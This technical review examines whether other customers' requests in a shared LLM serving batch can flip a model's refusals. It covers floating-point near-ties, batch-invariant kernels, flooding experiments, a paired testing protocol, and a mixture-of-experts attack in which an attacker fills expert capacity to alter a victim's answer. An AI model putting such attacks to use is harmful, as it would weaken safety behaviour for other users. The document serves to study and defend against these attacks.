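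The batch also affects the order of addition in other ways. Some kernels use a different hardware instruction for small batches, and that instruction may add numbers in a different order. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that the serving program also chooses which kernel to run, and its settings, based on quantities such as the number of tokens in the batch. When a model is spread over several GPUs, the program may choose how to combine their results based on how many bytes they have to send for the batch.

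Thinking Machines Lab attributes the varying answers to the server's load, which changes from one moment to the next. Many people instead think they vary because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they finish. But the kernels that a model normally uses to produce text add in a fixed order. Repeating one multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time, and a server that processes exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same answers. The cause matters for security because any customer can add to the load, while none can influence which core finishes first.

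Chance does play some part on some systems. According to vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*, the program's reproducible mode replaces a step in the LoRA calculation that otherwise adds results in the order they arrive. An endpoint that serves LoRA adapters may therefore give slightly different results even when the load has not changed.

### When two tokens are nearly tied

Most of these shifts have no visible effect, because greedy decoding still picks the leading token when it is well ahead. If the top two tokens are nearly tied, a change in the last digit can switch which one it picks.

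In an illustrative case, the pharmacy's request runs alone, and the first token of a refusal has a logit of 3.21 while the first token of a compliant answer has 3.18. When the same request runs in a batch of eight, the logits are 3.19 and 3.20, so greedy decoding picks the compliant token instead.

Shifts of 0.02 are realistic. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart, so a single different rounding at the end can move a logit by nearly that much. For larger logits the gaps are wider. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a near-tie of this kind in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. At the 280th step of an answer, one logit moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which are neighbouring values in bfloat16, and two tokens changed places in the ranking. However, the prompt was running alone, so no other request caused the change. The researchers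 traced it to one library for the attention calculation on the H100, and it disappeared when they switched that library off. An experimenter who sees an answer change in a batch therefore has to check whether it also changes when the prompt runs alone.

The illustration depends heavily on greedy decoding. If the server instead samples tokens at temperature 1, and these two tokens are the only serious candidates, the shift that reversed the greedy answer lowers the chance of a refusal only from 50.7% to 49.8%. Banterhearts Research Lab likewise expects ordinary sampling noise to swamp the effect at temperatures above 0. With either decoding method, the attacker can only affect prompts for which the top candidates were already nearly tied.

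Once one token changes, the rest of the answer usually changes too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on Llama-3.1-8B, then ran them again while requests arrived at six per second. The two answers to a request typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed for all 512. But after the first difference, they seldom matched again for more than a token or two.

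In the best-known demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with greedy decoding and answers of 1,000 tokens. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers first diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Since only eight answers differed from the rest there, most of the 80 versions must have come from later near-ties.

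Both birthplaces are correct, and a person may not notice the rewording. Many changes of this sort will be just as harmless, but others are not. Xin and colleagues found that a change in load alone altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, about 2.5%. Qi and colleagues tested 188 queries that require a model to write a command for another program to carry out. For two of them, the command changed when the neighbouring requests changed, so the program would do something different.

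None of these experiments measured refusals, which may change less often than wording because whether a model refuses usually depends on its first few words. A near-tie has to occur in those words to undo the refusal, while an answer of 1,000 tokens has many places to diverge. The next section covers how often refusals change.

### Length matters, meaning does not

The number and length of the other requests in the batch can affect an answer. The content of those requests has no effect as long as the model is dense, meaning that every token goes through all of its weights, and the server keeps requests properly separated.

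Requests in a serving batch never use each other's tokens, unlike questions joined by batch prompting. Gond and colleagues attribute differences in a token's output to how the GPU groups that token's own sums, not to the numerical values of the other tokens in the batch. If three of the attacker's jailbreaks were replaced with three cake recipes that had the same number of tokens, in the same places and at the same steps, the GPU would perform exactly the same additions for the pharmacy's request.

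Request length can affect an answer because it changes the shape of the calculation. In simple batching, the server pads every request to the length of the longest one, so one long request adds padding to all the shorter ones. More advanced servers pad less but have to cut long prompts into chunks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an example with two prompts of 6,000 tokens each and a chunk limit of 8,192. SGLang would normally fill the first chunk with all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. If the first prompt were 1,000 tokens shorter, the chunk would hold 1,000 more tokens of the second. Where SGLang cuts one customer's prompt, and therefore how it groups that prompt's sums, depends on how much text another customer sent.

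The meaning of a request can still affect other answers in the batch indirectly, through length. A request the model refuses may finish after a sentence, while one it answers fully can stay in the batch for hundreds of steps. Jailbreaks may also be longer than ordinary questions. An experiment that compares harmful neighbours with harmless ones has to match their lengths, or researchers may mistake an effect of length for an effect of content.

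Xin and colleagues list prefix-cache hits among the things that can regroup a request's sums, and a hit can come from another tenant's prompt with the same opening. Here the content of the other prompt does matter, but only in whether its opening tokens match the victim's. A jailbreak would have no more effect than harmless text unless the victim's own prompt began with the same jailbreak.

The rule can fail in other systems. It fails under dynamic quantization when the whole batch shares one rounding scale. In a mixture-of-experts model, expert routing can also make an answer depend on the other requests in the batch. A fault in the server's bookkeeping can break the rule too.

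An attacker has little control over this effect. They can send more requests, or longer ones, to change the order in which a replica adds numbers, but they do not know which of the other tenants' prompts are near a tie or how a given batch size would affect each one. Even adding a request may do nothing, since some kernels give the same bits over a range of batch sizes. Xin and colleagues found 18 settings for one model's expert layers that agreed exactly, and two settings of an attention kernel that disagreed on 31 of 32 output values. They could tell such cases apart only by measuring. Ordinary traffic also changes the batch size throughout the day, so a prompt that loses its refusal during an attack might have lost it without one. An attacker can keep the batches large for longer than they would otherwise be, but this helps only if large batches happen to produce fewer refusals than small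 ones.

### Batch-invariant kernels

A provider can remove the effect by always adding numbers in the same order. A batch-invariant kernel gives a request bit-identical results at any batch size. The stricter definition in *CoRun* (2026) also requires that the output not depend on which other requests are in the batch or on the request's position in it.

For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to divide the work the same way for every batch, even when another way would be faster. Attention is harder because it adds over all the earlier tokens of a request, and their number keeps growing. A normal kernel might divide 1,000 stored tokens into four pieces of 250, choosing the number of pieces to keep the GPU busy. The invariant version from Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of a piece instead, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With its kernels, the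 lab repeated the Feynman test and got 1,000 identical answers. Because the model tested, Qwen3-235B, is a mixture-of-experts model, this result also shows that expert routing added no variation of its own in that setup.

LMSYS ran similar checks when it built these methods into SGLang. In one test, it cut prompts of different lengths from the same long text and batched them at random. Over 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs for a single prompt, while the invariant mode produced one.

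The price is speed. Measurements of it vary a great deal:

| Measured by | Program and model | Quantity | Standard mode compared with invariant mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | vLLM, 8 billion parameters, one GPU | Time for 1,000 short answers | 26 seconds against 55, or 42 with a better attention kernel |
| LMSYS | SGLang, 8 billion parameters, one GPU | Time for 256 requests | 24% to 55% longer |
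| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, 8 billion parameters | Tokens per second on a fixed pile of work | 24% to 36% fewer |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang, 30 and 70 billion parameters, four GPUs | Delay per token of output | 1.59 to 6.34 times as long |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM, same models and GPUs | Delay per token of output | 2.83 to 10.3 times as long |

The reported slowdowns differ partly because they measure different things. A server that produces 36% fewer tokens per second needs 56% more time for the same work, which is close to the top of the range from LMSYS. The larger slowdowns come from live traffic, where a slower server also builds up a queue. In tests by Gond and colleagues, the invariant mode raised the median time for a complete answer from 2.15 seconds to 4.64 at 12 requests per second, and from 2.84 seconds to 10.6 at 18 requests per second. A provider that switched to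 this mode without buying more GPUs would be easier to overload, so its users would face a larger risk of late answers in place of a small risk of altered ones.

It also matters who measured the performance loss, because Gond, Xin and their colleagues all present a faster alternative, which looks better against a slow baseline. Thinking Machines Lab put the loss in its matrix multiplication at about 20%, whereas Gond and colleagues measured 63% for the lab's kernels on a multiplication taken from Llama-3.1-8B. But Thinking Machines Lab and LMSYS had good reason to report a small loss, and both still reported a substantial one.

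### Cheaper ways to get the same answer

Gond and colleagues noticed that the fast kernels nearly always produce the same token anyway. Their system, LLM-42, therefore generates tokens in the usual way and checks them afterwards. After every set number of new tokens, it runs them through the model again in a fixed-size block, which keeps the order of addition the same. If the second pass produces the same tokens, the server sends them to the customer. Otherwise, the server keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, uses the second pass's token at that point and generates the rest again. It also replaces the stored keys and values with those from the second pass, because small differences in the originals could affect later tokens.

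The check is fast because a GPU can process many known tokens at once, as it does with a prompt. Larger blocks lead to more repeated work, because a mismatch near the start of a block wastes all the tokens after it. The server had to regenerate about 7% of its tokens with blocks of 32 tokens, and 46% with blocks of 256. The researchers chose to check small blocks from several requests together.

The check's main advantage is that a provider can apply it to only some requests. In one test, 11 requests were running and only one needed a reproducible answer. Standard SGLang produced 931 tokens per second, LLM-42 produced 911, and SGLang's invariant mode, which has to cover the whole batch, produced 415. The pharmacy could ask for reproducible answers without slowing down the translators and programmers who share its replica by much.

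Each check in the LLM-42 prototype briefly pauses every request on the replica, and customers decide which of their requests need one. At 12 requests per second, with reproducible answers required for 2% of them, the median delay rose by only 3%. But a customer who required reproducible answers for every request would cause many more pauses for everyone else, so a provider would presumably want to limit the option or charge for it. The prototype also cannot yet reuse cached prefixes, which many endpoints rely on to save money.

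Other designs keep the shape of the batch constant. According to Qi and colleagues, *CoRun* processes prompts one at a time and generates tokens in a batch with a fixed number of places (256 in its published tests), filling the empty ones with dummy work. This wastes computation when the server is quiet. Qi and colleagues' own BlockLock fixes the number of rows and the width of each request's row, but lets the text and length of neighbouring requests vary within those limits. It was more than twice as fast as vLLM's invariant mode on the same work. Its guarantee holds only while the number of rows stays the same, so an operator has to keep that number constant at both busy and quiet times.

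Detent comes closest to normal speed. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation comes from the program that selects among them. Detent finds the few values through which the batch affects the selection, fixes them before the server starts, and tunes them to the expected traffic. Its delay per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times that of the standard mode. If other groups can reproduce this, speed will no longer be a good reason to let other requests in the batch affect an answer. With settings meant for a different kind of traffic, though, Detent could take about four times as long.

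*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, notes that even with batch invariance, answers can change with the number of GPUs over which a provider spreads the model. If an endpoint's replicas run on different numbers of GPUs, the same prompt may get different answers depending on which replica the gateway sends it to, and another tenant's traffic can affect that choice.

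### Which servers use them

The two main open serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, use batch-invariant kernels only if the operator switches them on. vLLM's developers describe their version as a beta feature and warn that it may reduce performance. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists the corresponding setting as off by default. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducible experiments, and Gond and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that its use was largely confined to debugging and verification.

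Commercial providers seldom describe their kernels, so it is harder to establish which ones they use. tianpan.co's *The deterministic seed your provider treated as a hint not a contract* (2026), a post on a personal blog, claims that no major provider has adopted batch-invariant kernels for its general endpoints. The claim is plausible because these kernels are slower, but a blogger cannot see inside every provider. A customer can partly test it by sending the same prompt many times with greedy decoding. If the answers differ, something other than the prompt is affecting them, but identical answers prove little because the prompt may not produce any near-ties between tokens.

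### Tracing refusal flips to the kernels

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) ran the same prompts with and without batch-invariant kernels to test whether the order of addition causes refusal flips as well as other changes in answers. The paper combines four studies, including Banterhearts Research Lab's flooding experiment, so the two sources are not independent.

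Kadadekar began with 55 cases from an earlier study in which a prompt's label, such as whether the model refused, had changed with the batch. The cases included tests of general ability as well as safety prompts, and came from three small models: 10 from Llama-3.2-1B, 19 from Llama-3.2-3B and 26 from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The requests were sent to the server at the same moment in 46 cases and as a ready-made batch in the other nine. Kadadekar reran all 55 on an H100 with vLLM 0.19.1 and greedy decoding, first with the standard kernels and then in the batch-invariant mode.

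With standard kernels, the text changed in 25 cases and the label in 22. All 22 were safety prompts. In the batch-invariant mode, neither the text nor the label changed in any case. All 110 runs finished without errors.

On that combination of software and hardware, the standard way of calculating caused the flips. If a scheduling fault or a mix-up in the cache had been responsible, at least some of the text should have kept changing. The result does not identify one kernel as the cause, because the batch-invariant mode also turns off some other optimizations. The fact that no text changed is more informative than the fact that no labels flipped, because comparing text doesn't rely on a program to recognize a refusal. Such programs make mistakes. When Kadadekar checked 63 apparent flips from the earlier study by hand, only 17 were real. Some of the 22 may likewise be refusals in different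 words.

The flips were not very stable. All 55 cases had been chosen because their labels had changed before, but 33 kept their labels this time, even with standard kernels. Of the 22 that flipped, 15 went in the same direction as before. A different GPU or a newer version of vLLM may select different kernels, which would change the logits differently. An attacker who found a vulnerable prompt on their own machine could not rely on it to behave the same way on a provider's.

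The experiment cannot show how often flips occur in general. The 40% rate (22 of 55) applies only to prompts chosen because they had already flipped, and Kadadekar says it is not an estimate for other prompts. A general estimate would require prompts chosen without regard to whether they had flipped before. The models had between one and three billion parameters, far fewer than those behind most commercial endpoints, and each ran on a single GPU.

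## Tests of whether neighbouring requests weaken refusals

Near-ties between tokens explain how a change in the batch can undo a refusal. Tests suggest that this does happen, but rarely, and that hostile neighbouring requests are no worse than harmless ones. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from the other three studies in Kadadekar's paper, all by Banterhearts Research Lab. The lab first varied the number of requests in the batch, then repeated this on more models, and then varied what the other requests asked for.

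### Changing the number of requests

The batch-size experiment (Study A in Kadadekar's paper) used the same three small models as the kernel test. The lab ran each prompt alone and then in batches of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, always with greedy decoding. The safety prompts included plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks, and questions that invite a stereotype or a popular misconception. The other prompts were multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and science, which served as a control. If batching changed the answers to those questions as often as it changed refusals, refusals would not be especially fragile.

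At first there seemed to be an effect, as the label changed for 0.51% of the safety answers and only 0.14% of the control answers. The lab had made most of its batches by sending requests at the same moment, so it also gave the server some ready-made batches to check whether the timing was responsible. The label changed for 0.80% of answers in those batches, and both methods gave the same result on whether the label changed for 99.4% of prompts.

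However, a program identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", and it made many mistakes. *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), the lab's revised account of the experiment, describes one. The program recognized "can't" with a straight apostrophe but not with a curly one, so it mistook some refusals for compliance. This produced five false flips, all from a single prompt. They were the only flips among the plainly harmful requests, so none remained in that group after the correction. The lab also had a second language model label some of the answers, and it agreed with the program about two-thirds of the time, only slightly better than chance.

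A larger correction came from the manual check, which found that only 17 of the 63 apparent flips were real. Most of the others were refusals in different words. Kadadekar estimates that the true rate of flips among the safety prompts was about 0.16%, almost the same as the 0.14% for the control questions. The control figure probably needs much less correction, because a program can read a multiple-choice answer from a single letter. Refusals therefore no longer look much more fragile than other answers. However, the correction depends on one reviewer's judgement, which nobody checked independently.

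The lab then ran a smaller test with 187 prompts per model, chosen partly because they had been unstable before. The label changed for 1.68% of the safety answers and 0.42% of the control answers. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic, but they can be compared across types of prompt. Labels changed in 3.1% of cases for questions about misconceptions, 2.6% for questions about stereotypes, 1.1% for jailbreaks, and never for plainly harmful requests. A request for bomb-making instructions is probably far from a tie between refusing and answering. The pharmacy customer's question about painkillers could be closer, because a model might reasonably answer part of it.

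### Fifteen models

Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026) describes the larger experiment (Study B), which used a different type of GPU. In pooled results from 15 models and about 106,000 scored answers, safety labels changed in 0.75% of cases and control labels in 0.80%. This time refusals showed no extra fragility, even without manual correction.

The rate of change varied far more between models than between safety prompts and control questions. TinyLlama's safety labels never changed, while phi-2's changed in 2.39% of cases. The method of safety training had no detectable effect, but with only 15 models, the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

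The best predictor of how often batching changed the label was how often it changed the model's text at all, with a correlation of 0.909. Some correlation is inevitable, because a label cannot change unless the text does. The result is still useful to an operator, who can check whether two sets of answers are identical without deciding which ones are refusals.

A low flip rate does not always mean a model is safe. One of the models refused only 25 of about 470 safety prompts when it ran alone, so it had few refusals that could flip to compliance.

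Flips to refusal outnumbered flips to compliance by 159 to 81. In the batch-size experiment, changes for the worse had outnumbered changes for the better by 26 to 18 after the apostrophe correction, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. So batching does not seem to weaken refusals in general. The pooled results exclude three larger models (7.2 to 14.8 billion parameters), which the lab tested separately.

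### The flooding experiment

In Study C, Banterhearts Research Lab tested whether the content of the neighbouring requests matters by keeping the intended batch size at eight and changing the other seven requests.

It used the same three small models and 468 safety prompts. Each model received each prompt alone, and then together with seven harmless requests, seven jailbreaks, a mix of four harmless requests and three jailbreaks, or seven requests of a kind that models usually refuse. The models ran on vLLM with continuous batching and greedy decoding, on a laptop GPU with 12 GB of memory.

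| Safe answers out of 468 | Alone | Harmless neighbours | Jailbreaks | Mixture | Refused requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 307 | 305 | 307 | 305 | 306 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 361 | 359 | 356 | 357 | 359 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 372 | 369 | 368 | 368 | 369 |

The largest change was a fall of 1.06 percentage points, for Llama-3.2-3B with jailbreaks as neighbours. None of the tests on individual models found a statistically significant change in the overall rate.

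The lab calls these figures refusal rates, but only 220 of the 468 prompts ask for something harmful. The others are the questions about stereotypes and misconceptions, where the safe response may be a careful answer and not a refusal. For the harmful requests alone, the lab's results by type of prompt imply that the three models together refused about 443 of 660 when they ran each prompt by itself. They refused about 441 when the neighbouring requests were jailbreaks and about 441 when the neighbouring requests were harmless, a net drop of about two in each case.

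Scores on the control questions hardly changed either. The lab ran 485 of them on each model, alone and with jailbreaks as neighbours. Two models got the same score both times, and the third's fell by the equivalent of one question.

Several smaller tests also found almost nothing:

- **Timing.** The lab sent the neighbours up to a second before or after the tested prompt. Llama-3.2-1B refused 120 or 121 of 200 prompts whatever the timing, and Llama-3.2-3B refused between 147 and 150. The lab estimated how long the requests overlapped by assuming that an answer took three seconds, but the smaller model usually took less than one, so some of these requests may not have overlapped at all.
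- **Jailbreaks among well-behaved neighbours.** If content could leak between requests, neighbours that the model refuses might make it more likely to refuse a jailbreak. The lab tested 120 jailbreaks on two models, with harmless neighbours and with refused ones. At most one answer changed in each comparison.
- **Fixed batches.** The lab compared continuous batching with batches that stay together until the end. Only one of 400 answers changed its label.

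The lab had also varied the neighbouring requests in the batch-size experiment, using 107 safety prompts per model. *Technical Report 138 v2* reports that the average safety score was 1.4 points higher with hostile neighbours than when the prompts ran alone for Llama-3.2-3B, and 0.9 points lower for each of the other two models. All these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

### Which way the answers changed

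When the neighbours were harmless requests, jailbreaks or a mixture, only 31 labels differed from those for the same prompts run alone. More worryingly, 28 of these had changed from refusal to compliance.

In the first version of its report, the lab left this out and reported no effect. That version also contained statistics that the lab could not trace to its data. The lab retracted it and published a corrected version, apparently on the same day. The lab had chosen the criteria for its other tests in advance, but it added the test of direction only after noticing the imbalance. A test chosen because of a pattern in the data is more likely to confirm that pattern, even if the pattern arose by chance.

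The figure of 28 out of 31 also excludes the batches with refused requests, which had eight flips to compliance and three to refusal. With those batches included, 36 out of 42 flips were to compliance, or 86% instead of 90%.

The lab compared these results with an even split. That comparison tests whether the overall refusal rate changed, because the rate stays the same only if as many prompts gain a refusal as lose one. Testing whether refusals are more likely to change than compliant answers requires a different baseline, because most of the answers were refusals to begin with. When the models ran the prompts alone, 1,040 of the 1,404 answers (74%) counted as refusals. If batching were equally likely to change any answer, about 74% of the flips would therefore go from refusal to compliance.

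The lab does not make the comparison with 74%, so the last two columns below are recalculated from its tables. They give the chance of seeing at least as many flips to compliance as the lab did.

| Neighbours | Flips to compliance | Flips to refusal | Chance if the expected split is 50:50 | Chance if it is 74:26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 8 | 1 | 2.0% | 28% |
| Jailbreaks | 9 | 1 | 1.1% | 22% |
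| Mixture | 11 | 1 | 0.3% | 14% |
| Refused requests | 8 | 3 | 11% | 69% |

Under the second assumption, none of the four results is surprising. The imbalance looks stronger when the first three are combined, since the chance of at least 28 out of 31 is 2.4%. With the refused requests included, the chance of at least 36 out of 42 is 5.5%.

But combining the results this way treats each flip as separate evidence, though many come from the same prompts. The lab compared every kind of batch with a single run in which the models answered each prompt alone. If a model happened to refuse a prompt in that run but complied in every batch, the prompt would count as a lost refusal each time.

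The lab's tables show that many of the same prompts flipped with harmless neighbours and with jailbreaks. Llama-3.2-3B stopped refusing two prompts when the neighbours were harmless and four when they were jailbreaks, but only two prompts had different labels when the lab compared these conditions directly. The two that flipped with harmless neighbours must therefore be among the four that flipped with jailbreaks. Across the three models, the same reasoning shows that six prompts flipped in both conditions, five to compliance and one to refusal.

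Extending the analysis to the mixed batches shows that the 31 flips came from only 15 to 19 distinct prompts, counting a prompt separately for each model. Of these prompts, 13 to 17 flipped to compliance and two flipped to refusal. If 74% of flips were expected to go to compliance, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 10% to 21% of the time. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think refusals are more fragile than compliant answers.

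The results suggest that these three models gave slightly fewer safe answers when prompts ran in a batch of eight than when they ran alone. If prompts were equally likely to gain or lose a safe answer, the chance of such an imbalance would be below 1%, even counting each prompt only once. The lab's explanation is that the models narrowly refuse more prompts than they narrowly comply with. The lab suggests recording the logits to check whether the prompts that flip are the ones with the smallest gaps, which would be a much better test than counting a few dozen flips.

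Alternatively, many of the flips may not be real. Neither the lab nor Kadadekar mentions a manual check of these 31, and it isn't clear how the lab labelled them. The lab's report says at the start that it used only pattern matching, but two later sections list a language model as a judge. Kadadekar's paper has the same contradiction, since its appendix says that a language model judged the answers without seeing the neighbouring requests, while its limitations section says that the labels came from pattern matching. Pattern matching seems more likely, because the lab's report explains why it did without a judge, which would have taken another 8 to 20 hours of computing. If the same share of these flips were real as in the manual check of the batch-size experiment, only about eight of the 31 would be real.

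Refusal rates might also explain why the imbalance went the other way in the experiment with 15 models. A model that usually complies has more compliant answers to change, so it should gain refusals more often than it loses them. Banterhearts Research Lab instead suggests that the smallest models have weaker refusals. The lab could test the two explanations by checking whether the direction of the flips follows each model's refusal rate or its size.

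### How large an effect could have gone unnoticed

The lab sent eight requests together, but the server might not have computed them in the same batch. The lab checked 11,151 answers and could confirm for only 2,466 (22.1%) that the intended neighbours had been in the batch. It calls this the experiment's most important limitation.

The lab then estimates how large an effect it could have missed. If neighbours affected only the 22.1% of answers that really shared a batch, a 10-point effect on those answers would lower the overall rate by only 2.2 points. The lab calculates that it could reliably detect an overall change of 4.7 points, so it warns that it could have missed an effect of up to about 21 points (4.7 / 0.221) on the answers that shared a batch.

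This warning is far too pessimistic. The experiment could detect a change much smaller than 4.7 points, because the lab used the same prompts in each condition and nearly all of them got the same label every time. The 4.7 figure would be right if the prompts had differed between conditions, since some of the difference could then come from the prompts themselves.

The lab's own paired analysis shows this. With jailbreaks as neighbours, the rate of safe answers fell by 0.64 points, with an interval from 0.26 to 1.02. If only 22.1% of the answers were affected, dividing by 0.221 gives an effect of about 3 points on those answers, with an interval from about 1 to 5. (The lab calls its interval a 95% interval, but it has the width of a 90% one. Correcting this barely changes the result.)

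Counting answers leads to the same conclusion. If 22.1% of the 1,404 answers shared a batch with jailbreaks, about 310 did. A 21-point effect would have eliminated about 65 refusals among them, but the lab saw only ten labels change in either direction.

Both calculations assume that every unconfirmed answer was unaffected. Some of those answers probably did share a batch, which would make the effect on each answer even smaller than 1 to 5 points. The lab has not analysed the 2,466 confirmed answers separately. They might not be typical of the rest, but analysing them would still be more informative than an estimate based on dilution.

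Harmless neighbours lowered the rate by 0.50 points and jailbreaks lowered it by 0.64, so any effect would come from sharing a batch with anyone. An effect of a few points would still matter if it applied to every answer on a large endpoint.

### Hostile neighbours compared with harmless ones

On a busy endpoint, the pharmacy's request would almost never run alone. Without the attacker, it would share its batch with ordinary requests, such as translation and coding. The effect of an attack is therefore the difference between running beside hostile requests and running beside ordinary ones. Comparing a flooded server with an idle one exaggerates that effect.

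In the lab's direct comparison, four prompts across the three models went from refusal with harmless neighbours to compliance with jailbreak neighbours, and three went the other way. The net loss was one refusal in 1,404. The 95% interval calculated from these counts runs from a loss of about 0.4 percentage points to a gain of about 0.3. If the neighbours affected only 22.1% of the answers, the loss among those answers could be up to about 2 percentage points. The experiment therefore can't rule out a small effect of hostile content, but it found no sign of one.

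This fits what is known about the mechanism, where the number and length of the other requests can matter but their meaning does not. The seven changed labels do not contradict this account, because the two sets of neighbours may have differed in length or shared a batch with the tested prompt at different times.

The lab warns that its comparison is less reliable because the jailbreaks were longer than the harmless requests, but this may be based on a mistake. It reports an average of 85.8 tokens for the jailbreaks and 58.5 for the harmless requests, a difference of 47%. These averages cover exactly as many prompts as the lab tested in each condition, which suggests that they describe the tested prompts and not their neighbours. The jailbreak average would then be higher because the lab ran its control questions with jailbreak neighbours but not with the other kinds, and the report would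 not show whether the jailbreaks were longer.

### What the experiments leave open

No independent group seems to have replicated these experiments, which use the same models, prompts and scoring programs. Another group could find a different rate just by recognizing refusals more accurately.

A larger model might have clearer preferences between refusing and complying, and so fewer near-ties, but the fifteen-model results suggest that guesses based on a model's general features are unreliable. Reasoning models could also behave differently because they write a long chain of thought before answering. This gives a small change more opportunities to grow, but also gives the model a chance to reconsider.

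The flooding experiment used batches of eight, far smaller than those the lab expects in production. In the batch-size experiments, which went up to 32, refusals did not suddenly become less reliable at any particular size. The lab suggests repeating the test of different neighbours with batches of up to 64.

All the tests used greedy decoding, but many applications sample at a higher temperature. Measuring refusal rates under sampling would require running each prompt many times in both conditions. If the model refuses a prompt about half the time, reliably detecting a one-percentage-point change would take roughly 40,000 answers in each condition. Testing many prompts would reduce the number of answers needed for each, but the experiment would still be much larger than any of these tests.

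### A paired testing protocol

Kadadekar recommends testing each model as the provider serves it, rather than stopping batching, which would greatly reduce throughput. In the batch-size experiment, Llama-3.2-1B answered about 26 times as many prompts per second in batches of 32 as it did one at a time. The procedure below follows Kadadekar's protocol, with additions that address the problems in the flooding experiment.

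1. **Use the real system.** Run the same prompts alone and at the batch sizes that customers will encounter, with the same model, numerical precision, serving program and GPU as in production.
2. **Repeat the baseline.** Run every prompt alone at least twice, to find answers that change even without neighbours. This also avoids comparing every condition with a single and possibly unusual set of answers.
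3. **Include control questions.** Ordinary questions show whether batching affects refusals in particular or all answers equally.
4. **Change one thing at a time.** To test the content of the neighbours, keep the batch size fixed and match the lengths of the hostile and harmless requests, including the lengths of their answers.
5. **Record each batch.** The server should log which requests it computes together at every step. The lab thinks this would need only a modest change to vLLM, and it would remove the uncertainty about the other 78% of answers.
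6. **Read the answers that change.** A program can find the candidates, but people should decide which ones are real, preferably two people who do not know which condition each answer came from.
7. **Count both directions.** Report lost and gained refusals separately, and choose the statistical test before looking at the results. The lab estimates that a reliable test of direction needs about 50 flips in each condition, which would take roughly four times as many prompts as it used.
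8. **Check the cause.** Run the prompts that flipped again with batch-invariant kernels, which removed every flip in Kadadekar's test. vLLM's developers list the models on which they have validated this mode and say that others may also work.

An operator with little time could start by checking whether the texts from the first step are identical. If batching rarely changes a model's text, it can rarely change a refusal, so the operator can spend the remaining time on models whose text changes more often.

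Kadadekar would also test quantization first, because storing a model's weights with fewer bits can weaken safety much more than batching can. *Technical Report 138 v2* gives safety scores for 55 harmful requests and jailbreaks at several levels of compression. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 80% with 8-bit weights and 20% with 2-bit weights. For Llama-3.2-1B, the score fell from 98% to 60%. The provider chooses the level of compression, so an attacker cannot cause this loss by sending requests, but it affects every customer who uses the compressed model.

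## Competition for experts in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, unlike in a dense model, the content of one customer's request can directly affect another customer's answer. If the server limits how many tokens each expert may process, requests compete for places, and a request's content determines which experts it competes for.

### Routing and expert capacity

An MoE model has a set of experts in most or all of its layers. At each of these layers, a small component called a gate or router scores every expert for the current token. The token goes to the highest-scoring experts, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, so it uses only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters on any one token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer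 and uses eight.

Gates do not always spread tokens evenly. To stop a few experts from becoming overloaded, some systems set an expert capacity, the most tokens an expert may process in one step:

capacity = (tokens in the batch × experts per token ÷ number of experts) × capacity factor

The part in brackets is the number of tokens each expert would get if the load were even. With a capacity factor of 2, an expert can take up to twice that many.

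Suppose the pharmacy's request is in a batch of eight, three of which come from the attacker. All eight are generating answers, so each contributes one token per step. If a layer has four experts, each token uses one of them, and the capacity factor is 1.5, each expert can take (8 × 1 ÷ 4) × 1.5 = 3 tokens. The gate sends the attacker's three tokens to expert 2 and chooses the same expert for the pharmacy's token. If the server assigns places in batch order and the attacker's requests come first, expert 2 is already full when the server reaches the pharmacy's token.

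When a token's chosen expert is full, some systems reroute the token to another expert that has room, and others drop it. A dropped token stays in the text but continues to the next layer without that expert's contribution.

If the attacker's three tokens had gone to expert 4 instead, the pharmacy's token would have kept its place. The batch would still have contained eight requests, so the outcome depends on the batch's composition and not just its size. The change is much larger than a rounding difference because the token loses the whole output of an expert. Batch-invariant kernels would not prevent this, since they fix the order in which the GPU adds numbers but not which experts process a token.

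An MoE model without a capacity limit does not have this problem, because each token goes to its highest-scoring experts no matter how many other tokens go there. This would explain why expert routing added no variation in Thinking Machines Lab's test.

### The first demonstration

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed that an attacker could use this competition to change another user's answer. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept in a toy setting. Mixtral-8x7B has no capacity limit by default, so they set a limit of 38 tokens per expert for a batch of eight 12-token prompts. They note that such a low limit would almost certainly make longer answers worse even without an attack.

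The victim's prompt asked the model to solve 1 + 1. The model gave "2" a probability of 25.9% and "1" a probability of about 20%. (The right answer probably scored so low because this version of Mixtral wasn't trained to follow instructions.) The attacker wrote the other seven prompts, changing them by trial and error to reduce the right answer's lead. At first, 37 of the attacker's tokens and one of the victim's filled the 38 places in one of the experts. After 60 attempts, the attacker's tokens took all 38, displacing the victim's, and "1" became the most likely answer.

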